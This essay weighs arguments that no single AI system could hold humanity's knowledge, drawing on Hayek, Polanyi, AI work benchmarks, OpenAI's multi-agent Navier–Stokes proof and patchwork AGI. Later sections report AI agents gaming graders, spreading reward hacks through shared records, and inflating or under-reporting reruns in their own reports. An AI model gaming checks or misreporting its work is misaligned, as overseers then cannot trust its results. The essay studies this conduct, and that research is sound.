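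In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that a score of 100% on their test was unlikely within a year, and named continual learning and hallucination among the main barriers. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when the software discarded its earlier reasoning, which suggests that memory was still a weakness 11 months later. Critics of Huang and Brockman can make a stronger case from that weakness than from any gaps in the model's factual knowledge.

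## Hayek's argument: knowledge held by people on the spot

A model could earn full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues without knowing that the left-hand oven in a particular bakery burns the back row of loaves. The baker knows this but has never had a reason to write it down. A model can't get such knowledge from training on text or from search, so it is the best remaining support for premise 2, that no single system could hold or acquire a stock of knowledge like humanity's.

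*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, makes the classic case for the importance of knowledge held by people on the spot. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could have that information. He conceded that a well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities. Hayek thought noticing an idle machine could be as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

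This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek pointed out that goods keep flowing only because people make new arrangements every day, for instance when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in. Such knowledge also gets lost in statistics, because a clerk who adds up a region's stocks lumps together things that differ in place and quality. For example, a report of 500 tons of coal doesn't show that 200 of them are behind a washed-out bridge.

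Language models now roughly match Hayek's panel of experts. Their exam results don't count against his argument, because it is about the knowledge that the panel would lack.

### A shortage of tin

Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to people on the spot and let prices supply what they need to know about the rest of the world. In his example, tin becomes scarce because a source has failed or someone has found a new use for it. Whatever the cause, users of tin only need to know that it now costs more, so they should use less.

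For example, suppose tin costs $20 a kilogram and a flooded mine cuts the supply to three firms by six metric tons.

| Firm | Tin it could do without | Price that would make it do so |
|---|---|---|
| Canner (could switch to glass jars) | 4 tons | $22 a kilogram |
| Foundry (could use another alloy) | 2 tons | $24 a kilogram |
| Solder maker (has no good substitute) | 2 tons | $40 a kilogram |

The price rises to just over $24. By then the canner and the foundry have given up six tons between them, and the solder maker still buys as much as before. A planner who didn't know the figures in the table might cut each firm's supply by two tons. That would take two tons from the solder maker, who values them at $40 a kilogram, and leave two extra tons with the canner, who values them at $22. The mistake would waste $18 on each of 2,000 kilograms, or $36,000.

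Hayek admitted it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to find the same solution. The market finds it without anyone having all the information. A price of up to $1,000, quoted to the cent, contains at most 17 bits, and the canner can act on it without having heard of the flood. Prices leave out some things that matter, such as whether the mine will reopen next month, which a canner would like to know before buying machinery for glass jars.

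The example supports premise 2, since no one gathers the three firms' figures in one place. But it counts against premise 3, that general intelligence requires knowledge as broad as humanity's. The canner responds sensibly to the price while knowing almost nothing about the tin trade, and a machine could read that price just as easily.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi identified a different obstacle. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into a curve whenever the bicycle tips. The radius of the curve has to be about

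*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *v* is the speed, *θ* is the angle of tilt and *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. At 5 meters per second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is 29 meters, and at twice the speed it is 117 meters. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner.

Polanyi also described a machine in Hungary for blowing light bulbs that failed for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. The German workers evidently knew something that did not come with the machine.

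Tacit knowledge was a serious problem for Cyc, whose staff had to put everything into words. It is less of a problem for neural networks, which can learn to recognize faces from labeled photographs without anyone stating a rule. But somebody still has to record examples of a skill or let the network practice it.

Knowledge can be missing from the record for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The bakery supplies an example of each.

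| Why the knowledge is missing | Example | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has bothered to write it down | Which oven burns the back row | A sensor, or someone to ask |
| The person who has it can't put it into words | How the dough feels when it is ready | Many recorded examples, or practice |
| The person who has it keeps it private | The lowest rent the landlord would accept | The landlord's consent, or clues from past deals |
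| Nobody knows it yet | Whether a new kind of loaf will sell | A trial, or a very good prediction |

The same knowledge can be hard to collect for more than one reason. A baker may be unable to describe the feel of the dough and also unwilling to teach it to a competitor. Cheaper sensors and better learning methods help a lot with unrecorded facts and skills people can't put into words, but much less with secrets and unanswered questions.

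### A world bigger than any agent

AI researchers have a more general version of Hayek's point. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, call it the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true however fast computers improve. One good reason to agree is that the world contains other agents with their own computers. If every trader buys a faster computer, the market each must predict also becomes more complicated.

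An agent in this position can't store everything, so it has to keep learning and forgetting. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, conclude that designers must make it take in, keep and discard the right information. Forgetting can improve predictions as well as save space. Suppose a bakery wants to predict how many days its flour will take to arrive. After each delivery it updates its estimate *m* by the rule

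*m* ← *m* + *η*(*x* − *m*),

where *x* is the time the delivery took and *η* is a number between 0 and 1. If 100 deliveries took two days each, and then a bridge closed and the next five took six days, the average of all 105 would be 2.2 days. With *η* set at 0.2, the rule gives 4.7 days, which is much closer to the truth. It does this by storing a single number and gradually discounting the past. Most language models are badly placed to learn like this, since their weights stay fixed after training (the problem of continual learning).

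Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about 2 bits per second. At that rate, 8 billion people awake for 16 hours would retain roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ bits a day, though much of it would be the same from one person to the next. That is about 460 times what a model with a trillion weights can hold, but it is only 115 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Collecting what people learn each day is therefore harder than storing it.

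The big world hypothesis rules out a machine that stores everything and never has to learn again. It still allows for a machine that outdoes any person or organization, since they are also tiny compared with the world. A shipping company can put its rivals out of business by having better knowledge of the world's cargo than they do, even if that knowledge is incomplete.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who think that different networks are converging on one shared representation of reality. If so, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds might cope with the real one straight away. Hayek's argument would still apply, because even an agent that understood perfectly how shipping works would have to find out which ship has an empty hold today.

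### Gathering what people on the spot know

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI removes much of Hayek's obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, and by letting headquarters process far more of it. Software can read old paper records and learn parts of an expert's skill from transcripts or recorded eye movements. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain already used a system to set when each shop baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. A shopkeeper might once have been the only person who knew that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's sales data can now show this too.

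They put the argument into a model of a company, such as a chain of cafés, in which each café is worth little without knowledge of its neighborhood. As long as only the local manager can have that knowledge, the model favors letting the manager own the café, because an owner has more reason to learn what the neighbors like. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is certain to do better if

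*λ* > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by *λ*, and *α* is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could get without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to be about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of only 50 cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a *λ* of just over 1.2 is enough.

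The model assumes that AI can make local knowledge transferable, so it doesn't show that AI can do this. As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to the share of sales held by the four biggest US retailers, which has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But chains also gain from buying in bulk, so their growth is weak evidence that headquarters now know what shopkeepers knew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people are still better at reading faces, handling rare cases and learning from a few examples, but they expect these advantages to shrink.

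Many copies of one model could also gather this knowledge. Each copy could work in one bakery, note which oven burns the loaves, and send its notes to a database that every other copy can read. A new copy could start with those notes, whereas a newly hired baker needs weeks to learn the ovens. The company might still leave most decisions to the copy in each bakery, just as Hayek would leave them to the people on the spot. Whether such a network counts as a single system is debatable.

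Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as easily decentralize power. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. With AI, a café owner might forecast demand as well as a chain does and no longer need the chain. This is a good objection to the prediction that companies will centralize, but it doesn't support premise 2, because Goldfarb also assumes that AI makes tacit knowledge easier to transfer.

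But pooling everything in one place may reduce accuracy. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that combine people's beliefs. In the model, replacing specialized local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one aspect of the world. This result is theoretical, but it fits Hayek's complaint about statistics.

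### Reasons to keep quiet

Hayek also noted that other people can use someone's local knowledge only by leaving the decision to that person or by winning their "active coöperation". People often have good reasons to withhold that cooperation. If a planner asked the three firms how badly they needed tin, the canner could protect its supply by answering $50 a kilogram instead of $22. In a market, the canner would have to pay for that exaggeration. Soviet factory managers likewise often understated what their plants could produce, because planners raised the next target for any plant that did well.

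This kind of secrecy can prevent worthwhile trades. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, then under fairly general conditions no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider adds money. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible rules, the two trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. A mediator can't reduce this loss by asking better questions, because it comes from each side's incentive to lie about what the item is worth to them.

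A machine might get around this by estimating a landlord's lowest rent from past deals and from how long the building stood empty, instead of asking. But people who know a machine is watching can change what they do, for example by leaving a building empty longer to seem less desperate.

People may also stop acquiring the knowledge that a machine is meant to collect. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers who don't own their cafés have less reason to study the neighborhood. In another mathematical model, from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), a society's shared general knowledge can eventually disappear if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts to learn.

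These are strong reasons to doubt that one machine will ever gather everything people know, but weaker reasons to doubt that a machine could know more than any person or company, because people face the same secrecy from one another. They overcome it by paying for information or earning trust, and an AI system could at least pay for information.

### Freelance work as a partial test

If machines can't acquire unwritten know-how, they should do badly at skilled work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them real jobs that freelancers had already done, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and audio. Each project comes with a client's brief, any files the job requires and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI's work passes if at least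 two of three evaluators think that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model the company released that November, about twice the 20.8% it lists for GPT-6 Astra. Better working conditions probably account for part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, since agents in the Fable 5 test had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize their drafts.

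The index is a much better test of Polanyi's argument than of Hayek's. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job, and they left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or being somewhere in person. This removes most of the local knowledge Hayek had in mind but leaves the professional's sense of what good work looks like. That sense seems partly tacit. When they tried scoring the work with checklists, they found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked for an overall judgment instead.

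Their analysis of failures is harder to interpret. Of the work that the 2025 agents produced, 45.6% was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% was inconsistent; some had more than one of these problems. An agent that delivers eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes isn't failing for lack of tacit knowledge. Poor quality is more likely to reflect a lack of craft. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring, for example, was much better than earlier attempts but had crude, rounded prongs. But an agent could also produce poor work because it can't see its own mistakes, and Mazeika and colleagues blame many failures on agents' inability to check and correct what they make. Udari Sehwag, one of the paper's authors, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that agents can do parts of a job but can't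 reliably finish all of it.

The categories therefore describe what was wrong with the 2025 agents' work, but not why. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is more informative. Later agents acquired much of what the first ones lacked, without anyone writing out the rules of animation or product design. They have been slower to acquire some perceptual skills. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game in 2026, though a skilled person can do either quickly.

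Tests on work inside an organization come closer to Hayek's concern. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best two models met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. They did worse on tasks that called for judgment or for picking up a pattern from examples. Given many charts in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that those two newer models also failed to meet the standard.

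Models can also fail when the local knowledge is on record. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which the facts a model needs are scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 did better than any other model but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models tended to miss details that become clear only when someone combines several sources. Recording everything employees write may therefore not be enough to give a company access to what they know.

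Often the model has no access to the relevant facts. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a researcher looked through a year of incoming emails and asked why AI hadn't written them. One was about a possible job, and an AI system wouldn't have known the researcher's schedule or whether the job was of interest. Access to a calendar would provide the schedule. But the researcher may not have decided about the job yet, in which case there was nothing for the system to find out.

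## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem: adding to the stock of knowledge

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models only pass on knowledge that people have found out. They compare the models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use information that others have gathered, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense it. A model condenses an enormous body of text, much as a price, in Hayek's account, condenses what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

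Farrell and colleagues argue that, unlike large models, people and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and choose new goals. In their view, imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. They don't expect more data and computing power to turn large models into innovators, but they accept that some other kind of artificial system might innovate. A 2026 sequel, *AI as Social Technology*, again calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

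If they are right, premise 2, that no single system could hold or acquire a stock of knowledge like humanity's, is stronger than the storage capacity of the weights suggests. A model might hold most of what people had published but would depend on them for new knowledge. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a good test of this claim.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, in units that make its density 1, the main equation is

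∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**.

In this equation, **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Viscosity makes a breakdown harder to produce because it tends to smooth motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

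OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, while the total energy stays finite.

Rearranging the equation shows why this was hard. Anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the force it would need:

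**f** = ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²**u**.

The terms on the right grow without limit as the breakdown approaches, so the force usually does too, and an infinite force producing an infinite speed would be no surprise. It is hard to find a flow in which the terms nearly cancel. If they come to 10,000 and −9,999 at some moment, for example, a force of 1 is enough. The terms must nearly cancel everywhere, right up to the breakdown, and leave a force without jumps or kinks.

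### How the agents divided the work

From September 1, 2026, OpenAI ran many copies of an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The copies worked as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. OpenAI's staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find one that breaks down. Staff also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the flow of such a fluid can break down even without an outside force.

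The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

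The agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Simon Willison used for an estimate covering all the problems OpenAI tried. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

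OpenAI's account doesn't explain which agents contributed what or compare the result with that of a smaller group. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would come to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler problem. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that effort was necessary.

### Whose ideas the agents used

The agents had much human work to build on. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they form what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", which breaks down. By 2023 the two mathematicians had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that wasn't smooth, because infinitely many smooth forces needn't add up to a smooth one. The remaining step was to make the total force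 smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up the same approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models. Scientific American dates their main advance to August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They announced the proof about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result.

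OpenAI says that it started its project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it later realized the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The pair had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it. The company said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

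The suspicion is understandable, because few mathematicians were using Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. But the agents could have found it without a leak, because the papers were public and the official prize problem includes versions with a smooth outside force. OpenAI also points out that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no outside force.

Whichever account is right, the system drew heavily on human knowledge and also found something that people apparently had not. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not made the force smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge had done so for the Euler equations, but for Navier–Stokes they had only an unverified proof of an easier version, so even their complete files would probably not have contained the answer.

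This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models only pass on what people know. A library holding all of Córdoba's papers couldn't supply the step that is missing from them. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they were writing about models on their own, whereas OpenAI added tools, a proof checker and thousands of agents working together. But then their claim wouldn't cover most of the agents now in use, which are language models with tools. A stronger reply would be that people chose the problem, because choosing new goals was part of what Farrell and colleagues meant by an agent.

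The result also weakens Bakshi's complaint that AI systems use the products of human knowledge without taking part in making them. Mathematicians who work on fluids will now have to build on this proof or find a better one.

### A training method that the models had not seen

A proof checker makes mathematics unusually favorable to machines. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in AI training, where feedback is slower and less reliable. The aim was to see whether models could match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one.

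This is a much easier version of Hassabis's Einstein test, in which an AI would have to derive special relativity from the science of 1900. Both tests work only if the model's training data ends before the discovery. In this case the discovery was recent, and the models' training data covered nearly everything that the people who made it had to build on.

Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

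Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

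The low scores reflect trouble carrying out a known idea as well as a lack of new ones. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did not fully match SDPO either. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models also had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, compared with millions for Navier–Stokes, and the two that had to invent a method were weaker than OpenAI's internal model.

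Other experiments on AI research have had mixed results. The company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access compete to speed up a training run. Some did well, but none found a fundamentally new method. The agents in *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* did much better at training a strong model with the help of a weaker one. Their score was

(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's potential − weak model's score).

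The agents reached 97%, while the best result people got by tuning existing methods was 23%. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, which helped them make progress but also led some to exploit flaws in the scoring.

In AI research, current systems do best when they can test ideas quickly and often. They have more difficulty when each trial takes hours and chance can hide a small improvement. Most of science has the same limit, which AlphaGo Zero did not face when it learned by playing against itself.

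### Copies of one model as a collective brain

The Navier–Stokes agents built on one another's work and ended up with something none of them had at the start. This resembles what Henrich and Muthukrishna call a collective brain, but the agents had some advantages that people lack. In the totem-pole experiment by Derex's group, newcomers needed much of their time to catch up with earlier players, whereas a new copy of a model starts with everything in the weights. Anthropic notes that agents have a breadth of knowledge "surpassing any person", so they have less need to divide knowledge among specialists. OpenAI also finished a better version of its model during the project and switched the agents to it, which no human group could do with its members' brains.

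What agents learn while working is harder to share, because other agents get only what an agent writes in a message or a file. No agent could usefully read all 2.7 million messages, which is presumably why OpenAI had Codex pick out the best ideas.

The main disadvantage of copies is that they are alike. In Henrich's model of how a skill spreads, a population improves only because learners vary and one occasionally outdoes the teacher. Copying the weights loses nothing, but if every copy does the same thing, ten thousand make no more progress than one. Agents vary somewhat because their prompts differ and the software picks each token partly at random.

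The cost of being alike is easiest to calculate when a group averages its members' estimates. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two members, then *N* members are as accurate as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 copies are worth about ten independent judges. A search for a proof is more forgiving, since one success is enough and a checker can recognize it. But if all the copies have the same blind spot, adding more of them won't help.

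In the weak-to-strong experiment, the nine agents tended to settle on a few ideas, such as having the model train itself. Henrich and Muthukrishna see the same risk in human populations that are too well connected. When the researchers gave each agent a different, vaguely worded direction to start from, the agents explored 11 families of methods. OpenAI's separate groups and varied prompts probably had a similar effect.

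Farrell and colleagues expected large models to have this weakness. Models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. As a remedy, the researchers suggest "society-like" groups in which models with different perspectives debate one another.

A large number of agents is not enough to make a collective brain. In early 2026, hundreds of thousands of agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites a large analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, which found that most agents never returned to their own threads and that most comments didn't engage with the argument they were answering. Other studies reached more positive conclusions about Moltbook. Its agents also had no shared task, so they had little reason to build on what others wrote.

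### Patchwork AGI

Some researchers, including James Evans, Farrell's co-author on the *Science* article, expect general intelligence itself to come from groups of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the traditional picture of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue from major transitions in evolution, which they regard as social.

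Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more than any one model. They describe an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, though it may look like a single thing. In passages quoted in Neely's *Agent networks* (2026), they say that a network's intelligence lies largely in its "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms". They add that a well-organized group can often outperform a nominally smarter single model.

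*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives a more specific version, called patchwork AGI, in which no single agent is an AGI and the general intelligence would belong mainly to a group of agents with complementary skills. One might read contracts, another keep accounts and a third negotiate, so that together they could run a purchasing department. Such agents might work inside an automated company or trade in a market, where prices would carry information between them, as Hayek described.

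If this is possible, the breadth argument loses much of its importance. Even if premises 2 and 3 were true of every individual model, an artificial system with general intelligence could still exist. The network would do the same work whether or not defenders of the argument counted it as a single system.

The Navier–Stokes project is only partial evidence for patchwork AGI. It shows that many agents can work together on a very hard problem, but they were copies of one powerful model rather than specialists with complementary skills. Single models already contain more knowledge across many fields than any person has, so a group would benefit more from lasting memory, which it could keep in shared files, than from added breadth.

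The evolutionary argument is also weaker than "almost certainly" suggests, because software doesn't share the limits that, in Rohin Shah's view, made humans depend on groups. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) more cautiously lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, new kinds of technology, and AI that improves itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats coordination as a plausible route, in which fully automated corporations might achieve far more than their members could separately.

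Groups may also make progress harder to notice. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an operator could greatly increase a group's abilities just by improving how its members communicate. Tests of the individual agents would not detect the change.

### Cheating spreads too

Agents that learn from one another can also learn to cheat. In an experiment described by Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 open problems to solve together. They correctly solved 37 in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through the agents' shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to pass off false solutions to the other 34 problems. About 24% of the agents resisted, for example by auditing fake proofs and warning others, but they had no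 way to stop the cheating, according to tbreak.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the team experiments, a shared record showed what other agents had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

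| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Record showed a cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
| New problem, after an empty record on the first | 32% |

The accepted cheat could have influenced agents by showing them a method that worked and by suggesting that the system allowed cheating. Vaid's results support both explanations. Many agents copied cheats labeled as rejected, which gave them a method but no permission. Permission also mattered without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

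Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Submissions had no label showing whether the system had accepted them. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Over the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

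Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if the system had not already approved the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater's work, but only 12 did after one warning and two after a second. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this doesn't show that one company's models are always more honest. But a group of copies of one model is likely to share that model's weaknesses and may have few members that behave differently.

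Human groups have a similar problem, because people also copy what seems to succeed without always knowing why. Copying adds to a group's knowledge only if the group can tell real successes from false ones. The Navier–Stokes agents had Lean to check their final proof, but most work has no equivalent of Lean, and DeepMind's agents had a grader they could fool.

An agent can be replaced with a fresh copy, a remedy that isn't available for people. When Vaid gave fresh agents only the notes of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on the new problem, close to the 32% among agents whose first record had been empty. But a fresh copy lacks any useful lessons that the earlier agent didn't write down.
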